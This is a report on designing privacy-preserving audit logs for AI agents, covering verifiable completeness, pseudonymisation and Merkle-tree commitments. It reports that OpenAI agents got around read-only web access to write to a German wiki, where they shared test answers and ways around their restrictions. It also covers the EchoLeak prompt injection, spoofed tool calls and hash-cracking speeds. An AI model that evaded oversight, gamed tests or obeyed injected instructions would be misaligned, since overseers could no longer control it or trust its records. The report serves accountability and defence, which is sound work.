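| Record touched | Within the tool's inputs and outputs | A reference to the record | Yes |
| Search terms | The full call | A query field | Often |
| Old and new contents | Tool state before and after | References to record versions, where the system keeps them | Yes |
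| Prompt and reasoning | Both, in full | No dedicated field | Often |

AuditEvent entries mostly point to data instead of copying it. This helps with disclosure because an entry can record that a program updated a certain booking while the booking's contents stay in the clinic's own system. These entries would be enough to answer most questions about which data an agent read or changed and whose it was.

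A log of what an agent read and changed would not explain why it did so. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send out confidential data. An access log might show that the assistant read the email and sent the data, but without the email's text, those entries would look like ordinary work. The model's written reasoning can also help explain its actions, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

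It seems best to keep two stores. The first would hold short entries with almost no personal content, and the second the references, contents and prompts, under tighter access and linked to the first by an event number. The cancellation might then look like this in the first store:

```
event:    0417     session: 9c2e     follows: 0416
time:     02:14:07
tool:     update_booking 3.2         permission: g-118
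table:    bookings                   column: status
action:   update   rows: 1           outcome: committed
```

The group can design most of these fields to hold no personal content from the start. It can record outcomes as fixed codes instead of error messages, which tend to quote the data that caused the error. It can also record the names of the columns a query returned but not their values, so a regulator learns that the query returned "reason for visit" without seeing any patient's reason.

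A log that leaves out too much detail can't show exactly what an agent did. A draft standard for identifying agents, from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets seven minimum fields for an audit log. Zhao points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that these include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. For the clinic agent, such an entry would show that it changed a booking but not which one, so the second store has to hold that detail.

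It is harder to decide how long to keep the second store. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins or when the agent does riskier work. They mention that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to keep nothing for some business customers. Thirty days could easily be too short for an incident like the Medicare break-in.

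### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Operators can sign log entries or chain them with hashes to make later edits detectable. Zhao uses a method adapted from financial auditing to explain why this isn't enough. A claim about an agent is auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The audit then reaches one of three possible verdicts.

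- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation.
- **Supported:** the records show that every relevant action was captured and that each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao considers a hypothetical firm that states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The statement gives no time period and doesn't define approval, so Zhao narrows it. For every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person must have already approved a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each write a separate log.

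At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but can't show what the agent sent, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the claim is true. When the logs arrive, all three agree about one email, and the server's log contains an earlier approval, so that email complied. To decide the claim for the whole month, the auditor still has to match every other email in the same way.

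A second email went to a press address. The agent's log records that somebody clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no permission for the email. This contradicts the claim, no matter how many other emails complied. A third email also has no permission on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The permission may have existed, so the auditor can't call this a violation.

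Finally, the auditor checks the signatures on the agent's log and finds them all valid. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot determine which of these happened, and the valid signatures do not help.

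Zhao draws three conditions from this case. The agent's actions must be covered by a record that the audited party doesn't write. Any approval must be tied to the details of the action it approves. And auditors must check completeness separately from integrity. Zhao proves that, under stated assumptions, no reliable rule can return "supported" unless these conditions are met.

The proof compares two possible histories that produce the same log. In the first, the agent did only what the log records. In the second, it also made one forbidden read and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell the two histories apart, so a rule that returns "supported" would be wrong in the second history, and a rule that returns "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signing the log doesn't help, because the entries and their valid signatures are the same in both histories.

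An experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, gives the argument some practical support. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is expected because a chain protects only the entries that go into it. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose their own signed format for agent logs. They concede that it has the same limit, because a valid signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact.

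Two of Zhao's assumptions seem generous to operators. The first is that an operator may omit actions but never invents them. Kainan and Hershman mention that an independent review of the Hugging Face attack found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an agent's own log may well contain misleading entries as well as gaps. The second assumption is that another team in the same firm counts as an independent writer. At the clinic group, one department might run the agent, the booking tool and the database. Its three logs would reveal an honest mistake, but a regulator that suspected a cover-up would want a log from outside.

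### Testing a finding of "no evidence"

Suppose an operator's agent has broken into a hospital's network and the operator reports "no evidence that patient records were accessed". The wording resembles the sentence OpenAI sent about the Medicare portal. Before anyone can audit this claim, someone has to specify what level of access counts as a read and what period the claim covers. For example, the operator could state that the patient database returned no rows to any connection the agent opened between four and five in the morning. The hospital's database log is the obvious record to require, because the operator doesn't write it.

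Suppose an operator claims that its agent read no patient's row in a hospital database during a particular hour. An authenticated log entry showing that the agent received such a row would contradict the claim. The hospital's log would support the claim only if it covered every connection in that hour and showed no such row. If the hospital has no log of reads and the operator supplies only its own, a regulator can't determine whether the claim is true.

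The original sentence would be true whether the verdict was "supported" or "undecidable", because an operator has no evidence of access if it searched a complete log and found nothing, or if it logged nothing. A regulator could therefore treat "no evidence" as undecidable until the operator says which records it searched, which of the agent's sessions they cover, and how the agent could have reached the data without leaving an entry. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to do something similar when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. It noted that the transcripts from OpenAI were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set.

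For a server that holds no patient records, a list of its tables can replace the log. Claims about permission need more evidence. If the clinic group says that its agent changed only bookings it was allowed to change, a violation would be a change made without permission, and one can confirm that a permission is missing only by checking a complete authorisation log. The permission also has to cover the specific change. A manager who approved "move the appointments for 12 May" didn't approve cancelling Helen Price's follow-up, even if the log shows a click on "approve" a few minutes before the cancellation.

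### A record that the operator did not write

Public documents about agents describe logging far more often than independent checks. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 research papers, technical documents and governance sources. They found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, but validators independent of the agent in only four. Developers may have controls they don't publish, but outsiders often have to rely on records kept for another purpose.

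Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board to exchange test answers and ways around their restrictions. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. Reuters reported that the researchers found the activity in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents.

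The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but Benton (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that they got around this by exploiting a web request. An access record compiled from the agents' permissions would have shown no writes. The wiki kept every edit, and according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers used its edit history to rebuild pages that had since disappeared. The site had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so there was little human activity to confuse with the agents'. On a busy wiki, a count of the agents' edits would have been much less certain.

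Other published totals differ. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages from agents with 3,700 distinct self-given names. Some of the gap is probably because one total is of messages and the other is of edits. The number of agents is less certain than the number of edits, because an agent can use more than one name or share a name with another agent.

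The wiki's history shows what was written there, but not who wrote it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette* reports that the researchers attributed the activity to OpenAI based on the agents' names, the kind and speed of their tasks, links to Microsoft's Azure servers, and later visits from network addresses associated with OpenAI. OpenAI has since confirmed the incident, but without its internal transcripts the researchers couldn't tell how the agents had found the wiki. An independent record of one website covers only that website, and the researchers' count did not include every site the agents used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more gathering places soon after the report came out.

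On 7 September, three days after the researchers published, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report was filed, although Article 55 requires such reports without undue delay. OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks. It had classified the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and so treated it as a subject for research papers rather than a security incident to announce. OpenAI also said that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

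Regnier said that incident reports must be precise and accurate about the measures a company plans to take. The Commission can compare what OpenAI's report says about the edits with a count that OpenAI had no part in. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, wanted the AI Office to conduct independent evaluations instead of relying on companies' own reports.

### Why reads leave less behind

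A wiki keeps old versions of its pages so that editors can undo mistakes and vandalism. Opening a page doesn't create a new version. At most, it adds a line to the web server's log with the time, a network address and the page requested. Usually only the site's administrator can see that line, and many sites delete such logs after a few weeks. If a search engine or a cache supplies a stored copy of the page, the site receives no request. The edit history of DseWiki could therefore show which agents had posted answers, but not how many others only read them.

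Databases also tend to record writes more fully than reads. Most log every change because they need that log to recover after a crash. Recovery doesn't require a record of reads, so somebody has to switch on separate logging for them. Many organisations don't, because reads usually far outnumber writes, and logging them all takes up storage and can slow the system down. Hospitals are a partial exception, as their record systems commonly log each time someone opens a patient's file, which helps catch staff who look up their neighbours. But an agent that queries the database directly may bypass the application that writes this log.

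Even when a database logs reads, it often stores only the query text, not the rows returned. To find out whose data the agent received, the clinic group would have to run the query again, and by then the results may have changed. A search for active bookings on 12 May returned Helen Price's booking shortly before 02:14. The same search at 08:30 would omit it, because the agent had cancelled it in between. If the group has a backup and a complete transaction log, it can rebuild the table as it stood that night and repeat the search on the copy. That takes time and works only while the group keeps both the backup and the log.

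The group could instead log the identifier of every row returned. It would then know exactly which records the agent had read, but it would also create a permanent list of who is a patient at which clinic. Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention, but for reads the field needed is nearly always the one that identifies the patient.

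## Redacting names and replacing them with codes

The simplest way to protect patients is to edit the log before sending it. Redaction deletes a field. Generalisation replaces a value with a broader one, such as replacing an exact time with the hour. Coding replaces an identifier with a pseudonym that anyone holding the key or table can trace back to the identifier. The clinic group would probably use all of these, and nearly every edit would also remove something the regulator might want to know.

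### One entry, edited step by step

This is the entry for Helen Price's cancellation before any editing, with an invented ten-digit patient number added:

```
event:      0417
time:       02:14:07
tool:       update_booking
clinic:     sexual health
patient:    4820117356, Helen Price, born 1991
old value:  12 May, 09:20, follow-up on test result
new value:  cancelled
```

| Edit | What the regulator can no longer find out |
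|---|---|
| Delete the name | Very little, as long as the patient number remains |
| Delete the birth year | Whether the fault affected children |
| Delete the reason for the visit | Whether the cancellation was medically urgent |
| Delete the clinic | Whether the agent touched especially sensitive records |
| Round the appointment to the month | How much notice the patient had |
| Round the time of the action to the hour | Which line in the database's own log matches this entry |
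| Give only the table, not the record | Whether the agent changed 37 bookings or one booking 37 times |
| Delete the patient number | How many people the 37 changes affected |
| Replace the patient number with a code | Who the patient is, unless someone traces the code |

The time of the action can reveal whose record the agent changed. If the booking system texted Helen Price as soon as the agent cancelled her appointment, anyone who saw her phone could match the text to the entry. Rounding the time prevents this, and the event number still shows the order in which the agent acted.

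The group can preserve some of the lost answers by working them out before it deletes the details. A nurse could grade each lost appointment as urgent or routine, and the group could send the grade instead of the reason. It could replace the birth year with "adult" or "child". The regulator would have to trust these labels, though it could ask to see the reasons behind a few grades that it picks itself. The edited entry might look like this:

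```
event:      0417
time:       02:00 to 03:00
tool:       update_booking
patient:    P-58213, adult
old value:  appointment in May, urgent
new value:  cancelled
```

### Three ways to make a code

An attacker can reverse a hashed patient number by hashing every possible value and finding the match. The same attack works on a doctor's appointment slots, although a ten-digit patient number has far more possible values (10^10).

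Trying them all still takes less than a second. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that when the security firm Specops tested a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, it computed about 27.7 billion hashes a second with the common function SHA-256. At that rate, 10 billion hashes take 0.36 seconds. One run reverses the codes of all 412 patients, because the attacker can compare each guess with the whole log. The attacker then has patient numbers rather than names, but the group's staff, referring doctors and insurers may all have lists that match numbers to names.

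Some hash functions, such as bcrypt, are deliberately slow. The forum user maxdha (2025), in *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, reported about 9,900 bcrypt guesses a second per card at a common setting. At that speed, testing all 10^10 numbers would take about 12 days, which wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Someone who already had a list of the group's 200,000 patient numbers could test them all in 20 seconds.

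A keyed hash solves this by mixing a long secret key into the calculation, so an attacker without the key can't test a guess. *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) considers this approach for a system that counts passing phones by their hardware addresses, which are also too short to hash safely on their own. With a 256-bit key, a million graphics cards of that time would need more than 10^53 years to try every possible key. But if the key leaks, the attacker again needs only 10^10 guesses, which take about a second.

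With random tokens, the group draws a code at random for each patient instead of calculating one, and keeps a table of which code belongs to whom.

| | Plain hash | Keyed hash | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trace a code | Anyone, by guessing | Whoever has the key, by guessing | Whoever has the table, by looking it up |
| Same code for a patient in a later report | Always | If the group keeps the key | If the group keeps the table |
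| Same code in several separate logs | Always | If each system has the key | If each system can use the table |
| Cost of letting the regulator check one code | The regulator can check them all | The key exposes every patient | One row exposes one patient |

For a single incident, random tokens seem best because the group can reveal one row of the table at a time. The regulator has to trust that nobody has altered the row, unless the group committed to the table beforehand. Keyed hashes are more convenient when the agent's log, the booking tool's log and the database's log all need the same code for the same patient. HIPAA is another reason to prefer tokens. Its de-identification rules let an organisation keep a code for tracing records only if the code isn't derived from information about the patient. This appears to rule out even a keyed hash of the patient number.

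### Who should hold the key

Someone at the clinic group needs to be able to match the codes to patients, because a regulator may ask about a particular cancellation and staff may then have to phone the patient. The data protection officer is a better choice to keep the table linking codes to names than the team that runs the agent. That team may already have access to patient records, but it has the most reason to alter the table to match a flattering report.

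If the regulator holds the key, coding protects patients from outsiders who obtain only the log, but not from anyone with access to both the log and the key. An independent third party, such as a notary, makes more sense when the regulator distrusts the group, because the group then can't lose the key on purpose, but one more organisation can identify 412 patients. Destroying the key immediately would slow down every follow-up question, and the codes in a corrected report would no longer match those in the original.

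The group should also use a new key or table for each incident and each recipient. If a health inspectorate and a data protection authority receive different codes for Helen Price, a thief with both files can't use the codes to match her records. The thief might still match them by event number or time, so those may need changing too.

### Counting people without linking their visits

If each person has one code across the whole log, the regulator can confirm that the 480 records the agent read belong to 412 people and that its 37 changes affected 35 of those people. The regulator can also see whether the agent cancelled two appointments for the same patient.

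The same code also connects everything the agent read about that patient. Suppose the agent read two of Helen Price's bookings, the follow-up at the sexual health clinic and a physiotherapy session, and the group sends the regulator a version that keeps clinics and appointment times. A colleague who gets hold of that version and knows when she goes to physiotherapy can find the session and search for its code. The colleague then learns about the sexual health clinic, although that entry alone would not have identified her.

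The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board adopted in July for public consultation, offers a way to check for this. It sets three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can connect a person's record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to deduce something specific and meaningful about one person.

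Data that meet all three criteria are safe to treat as anonymous. If they fail any one, the organisation has to examine whether somebody could identify a person in practice. The board defines a record as all the values known to relate to one individual, so giving each person a single code produces the largest possible records. The board notes that larger records are more likely to be unique.

The group could instead use a new code in every entry, which prevents linking but also prevents the regulator from counting people. A compromise is one code per patient per clinic. The regulator can then count patients correctly within each clinic, but adding those counts together will double-count anyone who attends two clinics. The group can state the overall total separately. The regulator can't check that additional number from the log, but the compromise still seems reasonable when some of the clinics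 are as sensitive as this one.

### The Australian claims data

A release of Australian health data shows how codes can fail, and how patients can be exposed even when their own codes have not been broken. On 1 August 2016, the Department of Health put online the claims of a random 10% of people in Medicare. The data covered almost all their publicly funded medical services from 1984 to 2014 and their subsidised prescriptions from 2003. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, investigated the release, and its report, *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), puts the number of people at about 2.5 million. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) puts it at 2.9 million.

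The department replaced the identification numbers of patients and providers (doctors, midwives and so on) with codes, reduced birth dates to years and locations to four regions, and removed rare treatments. It also shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days in either direction. But it moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so the number of days between two visits remained exact.

The providers' codes failed first. To make one, the department fed the provider's number into a random number generator as the seed, or starting value, and mixed the output with part of the original number. A generator given the same seed always produces the same output, so the only secret was the details of the method, much like a plain hash. The website outlined the method. Culnane and his colleagues guessed the rest, tested the guess on the published data and decrypted every provider's number,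 as they explained in *Understanding the maths is crucial for protecting privacy* (2016). The department took the data offline the day it found out, but by then people had downloaded it about 1,500 times. Assigning each provider a random number would have prevented the attack.

The researchers looked up facts about well-known Australians in news stories and on Wikipedia, then searched the data for matching records, without breaking the patients' codes. Teague first searched for herself. The data contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. When she added her children's exact birthdays, allowing for the shifted dates, no record matched. She was not in the sample, but if she had been, anyone who knew these facts could have found three decades of her medical history.

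Culnane and colleagues made 43 searches for other people, based on births, sports injuries and operations. Seven searches returned a single match, and they estimated that three or four of those matches were right. They couldn't be sure because nine out of ten Australians were missing from the data, so a match might have been someone else with a similar history. They rejected one promising match, for a man tested for tuberculosis, after finding four such tests in national statistics for his state and age group around that date.

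Blurring the dates further would have given limited protection. With shifts of up to 14 days, more than 55,000 mothers in the data had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. The number was 30,000 with shifts of up to 28 days and more than 9,000 with up to 90 days, but shifts that large would make the data useless for much research on pregnancy.

The OAIC found that providers were reasonably identifiable, and that the department had broken the law by disclosing their information and by preparing the release with too little care. It did not consider patients "reasonably identifiable", because identifying them took so much effort and the risk to any given patient was so low, though it accepted that the researchers had probably identified a few. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) disputes the finding about patients, on the grounds that the researchers had already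 identified several with confidence.

The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the risk to the typical patient or to the most exposed one. The EDPB's draft guidelines consider the most exposed, counting a dataset as a whole as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. The Australian data would probably fail that test, as would a clinic log that protected 409 patients but let readers recognise the three whose bookings at the sexual health clinic were changed.

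One night's log contains far less about each patient than 30 years of claims, which makes this kind of search harder. But the log covers every patient whose records the agent used that night, whereas the claims data covered only a 10% sample. If Helen Price mentions at work that the clinic's computer cancelled her appointment that night, her colleagues know for certain that one of the entries is hers. Culnane and colleagues thought their searches would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 very confident identifications if the claims data had covered the whole population.

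### Free text in prompts and tool results

So far the group has known which field held the patient's name, but prompts, reasoning, emails and error messages have no such field. For example, a receptionist may have asked the agent to "move Helen to Thursday, she's worried about her result", and the booking tool may have returned a note with her sister's phone number.

Software that searches text for personal data typically uses fixed patterns to find phone numbers and patient numbers, and a statistical model to recognise names from context. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) applies one such detector, Microsoft's Presidio, to the data that flows between an agent, its user and outside tools while the agent works. For an access record, the data coming back from tools matters most, because it contains what the agent read. The data the agent sends to tools can be sensitive too. Zheng, Chen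 and Hu found that many agents, including some powered by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process social security numbers through third-party tools, so such a number could end up in the tool's log as well as the agent's.

Name detectors can miss nicknames, misspellings and surnames that are also ordinary words, such as Price. Even a low miss rate matters because one missed name can reveal which patient a code refers to. If the free text names patients 900 times and the detector finds 98% of the names, it misses 18. If one of those is in an entry that also contains the patient's code, a reader can link the name to every other entry with that code.

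A miss rate measured on news articles or hospital letters may not apply to an agent's log, which mixes conversation with program code and database output. The group would do better to measure the rate on its own log. Two people could mark every name in a random sample of entries by hand and compare their list with the detector's. Even if the detector finds all 300 names in the sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, or nine missed names out of 900. Detectors also delete harmless words, which may be the ones that explain the fault.

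Text can identify a person without naming them. In a small town, "the deputy head who fainted at sports day" is enough. Finding that person used to take someone with time to spare, as the Australian searches did. A language model with a search tool can now pick out the identifying details, look for people who fit them and compare the candidates, for all 412 patients and at little cost. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB expects AI, and agents in particular, to reduce the time and cost of re-identification. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the privacy of logged user data among the unsolved problems of monitoring AI systems, and cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information that organisations had coded or aggregated.

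This makes redacted text risky to rely on for long. A regulator may keep its copy for years while tools for identifying people improve, and the group can't redact that copy again.

Handling free text separately from the rest of the log therefore seems sensible. For tool results, the group could send the column names and patient codes instead of the text. There are usually far fewer prompts than tool results, so a person could redact the prompts by hand after the detector has run. The regulator would then know what staff asked the agent to do, but not whether something the agent read had caused it to act wrongly. If the group suspects that a booking note contained hidden instructions, it has to disclose that passage, or at least let an inspector read it.

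### Whether coded data is still personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so a recipient would have far fewer duties if the coded log were anonymous. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name, and kept the information needed to link the codes to the names. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

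The court held that coded data is personal data for a holder if that holder has means that are reasonably likely to be used to identify the people it describes, so the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. But the court judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

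The coded log therefore remains personal data for the clinic group, because the group can trace the codes. If the group sends the log to a consultant, it must already have told patients about such recipients, even if the consultant can't identify anyone. Disclosure to a regulator is a little different, because the GDPR's definition of "recipient" excludes public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry.

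Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a regulator would find it hard to argue that the coded log is anonymous in its hands as long as it doesn't ask for the key. Where the law provides a way to obtain the additional information (here, the key), the board considers it "objectively clear" that this way is reasonably likely to be used. Article 58 of the GDPR provides one by giving data protection authorities the power to demand information.

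A regulator investigating the clinic group has a right to the information needed to trace the coded records, so one of the board's examples gives the regulator less support than it first seems to. In the example, a media company gives coded information to a local public authority and keeps the information needed to trace it. The company concludes that the data is anonymous for the authority, because the law prohibits outsiders from getting into the company's servers and the authority obeys the law. The authority also has no right to the information the company kept.

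The regulator would probably also fail with the stronger argument that it may demand only what is necessary, and so has no right to the key if coded entries are enough. The guidelines rely on *Breyer*, a 2016 case about whether a visitor's internet address was personal data for a website's operator. The operator could learn the visitor's name only indirectly, by going to the authorities after something like a cyberattack, but the court still counted this as a means likely to be used. A regulator that can order the group to hand over the key could identify people much more directly.

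Destroying the key wouldn't be enough to conceal patients' identities either, because an inspector with access to the booking system could look up event 0417 in the original log and read Helen Price's name. A promise not to ask for names would also be insufficient. The board says that a contractual ban is not equivalent to a legal one, and it warns against relying on a lack of motivation, since motives change and people can be identified by accident. A law prohibiting the regulator from tracing codes might be enough if enforced, but the regulator would then be unable to find a patient who needed help.

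A regulator with powers of investigation should therefore protect the coded log as personal data. So should an expert who analyses the log on the regulator's behalf, because under the guidelines, data is personal for such a processor if it is personal for the organisation it works for. A foreign agency with no power over the group might be able to treat the log as anonymous, but only if it could not get the names through an authority that has that power.

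If a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to somebody who may be able to identify the people in it, the board regards the data as personal for the holder too. It cites a case about an EU press release in which the court considered what investigative journalists could find out. A regulator that expects to publish the coded log entries must therefore consider whether Helen Price's colleagues or a reporter could use them to identify people.

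These guidelines are a draft, and the board took comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The law may also change. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reproduces the proposed wording, which added that information does not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. That would have contradicted the board's view on passing data on.

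The member states removed this change. An explanatory note from the Council of the EU attributes the deletion to a majority of delegations. The Council's position of October 2026 keeps the present definition and adds an Article 25a on when coded data is personal. According to Lewis Silkin, the article follows *EDPS v SRB*, so the same data can be personal for the organisation that coded it and its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no means reasonably likely to identify anyone. This could help a consultant that receives the clinic log for its own research, but probably not a regulator that can demand the key, because the Council's text keeps the same test.

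## Fixing the whole log in advance and opening only parts of it

A regulator that receives a redacted or coded log can't tell whether the group also altered or dropped entries while editing it. To address this, the group can release a commitment before anyone asks questions. A commitment is a short value that fixes the content of the whole log without showing it. The group can later open a few entries and prove that they belong to the log it committed to.

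### From one hash to a tree

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the data, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If the clinic group hashes its log at the end of the night and gives the regulator the hash, it can't swap in a different log later without the regulator noticing. But the regulator can check the hash only by hashing the entire log, so the group would have to hand over the whole log.

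In a hash chain, the group computes a value for each entry from that entry and the value before it:

```
C_i = H(C_(i-1) || X_i)
```

Here X_i is entry number i, H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Changing entry 417 changes its hash value and every later one, so the last value commits the group to all 1,200 entries in order. But to prove that entry 417 is in the chain, the group has to supply data for each of the 783 entries after it.

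A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. The group hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, the root. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                    root
            /                 \
        H(1-4)               H(5-8)
       /      \             /      \
   H(1-2)    H(3-4)     H(5-6)    H(7-8)
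   /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
  h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the group sends the entry with three hashes, h4, H(1-2) and H(5-8), which are called an inclusion proof. The regulator hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get H(3-4), combines that with H(1-2), and combines the result with H(5-8). If the final hash matches the root the regulator already holds, the entry is in the log.

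Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. The clinic's 1,200 entries need 11 hashes, because ten levels hold 1,024 entries and eleven hold 2,048. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 352 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that one event was present, while a tree needed about 3 KB. The tree also lets an auditor who holds Monday's and Friday's roots use a similarly short proof to check that Friday's log still contains everything in Monday's.

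The group has to put the root outside its own control before it has a reason to edit the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes a hash-chained log and acknowledges that someone with full access could rewrite all of it and recompute every hash. Only an earlier hash stored elsewhere would expose this. The group could also keep two versions of the log and give each regulator a different root. The regulators would discover this only by comparing their roots.

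### Why each entry needs a salt or encryption

The hashes in an inclusion proof can leak information about other entries. In the diagram, the proof for entry 3 includes h4, the hash of its neighbour. Suppose the neighbour is a booking change whose only unknown fields are the patient and the appointment time. With 200,000 patients and at most 18,000 slots for one doctor in a year, there are at most 3.6 billion possibilities. The graphics card that cracked the hashed patient numbers could try them all in about 0.13 seconds.

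The remedy is to add a salt, a long random value, to each entry before hashing it, and to reveal the salt only when opening that entry. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), an internet standard for signed data, recommends at least 128 random bits. The same card would need about 4 × 10^20 years to try every 128-bit salt. Each entry needs its own salt, because opening one entry would reveal a salt shared with the others.

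The group could instead encrypt each entry and hash the encrypted version. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, did this for devices that an attacker might capture, such as electronic wallets. Each entry had its own key. A reviewer could verify the whole chain without reading it, then ask a trusted computer for the keys to particular entries. After writing an entry, the device replaced its secret with a hash of that secret and destroyed the old one. An attacker who took over the device therefore couldn't read earlier entries or change them unnoticed, though nothing could protect entries written after the takeover.

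Most later designs combine these elements. *NovaFabric* (2026), a logging system for agents, traces its method from Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps, through both papers, to Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* (2026) also applies the Certificate Transparency model to agents.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes one of the more complete designs for agents and tests a prototype. Software between the agent and its tools records each action under eight headings. The right-hand column applies these headings to the invented cancellation.

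| Field | Content | Helen Price's cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | `update_booking`, her patient number, "cancelled" |
| Policy evaluation | Automatic rules that checked the action, their verdicts and version | Booking rules, version 7: allowed |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what they were shown | None |
| Execution | The exact command or call sent to the tool | The database update |
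| Effects | The result, any change of state, or an error | Old and new booking |
| Context provenance | Sources and earlier results the agent relied on, and whether the system was live or a test | The search for bookings on 12 May, live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes identifying the versions of the agent and its tools | `update_booking` 3.2 |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that requested the action, and the authority it passed on | None |

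The effects field holds most of what a regulator wants to know about reads and writes, and most of the personal data. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning because reasoning differs between models and raises privacy concerns, and because model providers may forbid customers to log it. This removes one source of personal data, but investigators may want the reasoning when they try to explain a fault.

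The recorder splits each event into a payload and an event record. The payload contains the eight fields, and the recorder encrypts it and stores it separately when selective disclosure is switched on. The event record is a short, readable entry with an event number, a time, the tool's name, a hash of the payload and a hash of the previous record. The recorder builds its chain and tree from the event records alone, so a regulator can verify both without seeing any payload.

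Events are grouped into epochs, of 100 events in most of the tests. At the end of epoch t, the recorder computes the Merkle root M_t and combines it with the previous epoch's result:

```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous root. The recorder then publishes the epoch root R_t on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep, so that the operator can't quietly change it. This step is called anchoring. Each root depends on the one before, so if the operator deletes a whole epoch, the next root no longer matches. The clinic's log would have 12 epochs. Proving that one event belongs to its epoch takes seven hashes and the previous epoch root, 256 bytes in total.

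The encryption keys form a similar hierarchy. HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, computes an epoch key from a master secret, and an event key from the epoch key and the event number:

```
K_t     = HKDF(master, epoch number)
k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event number)
```

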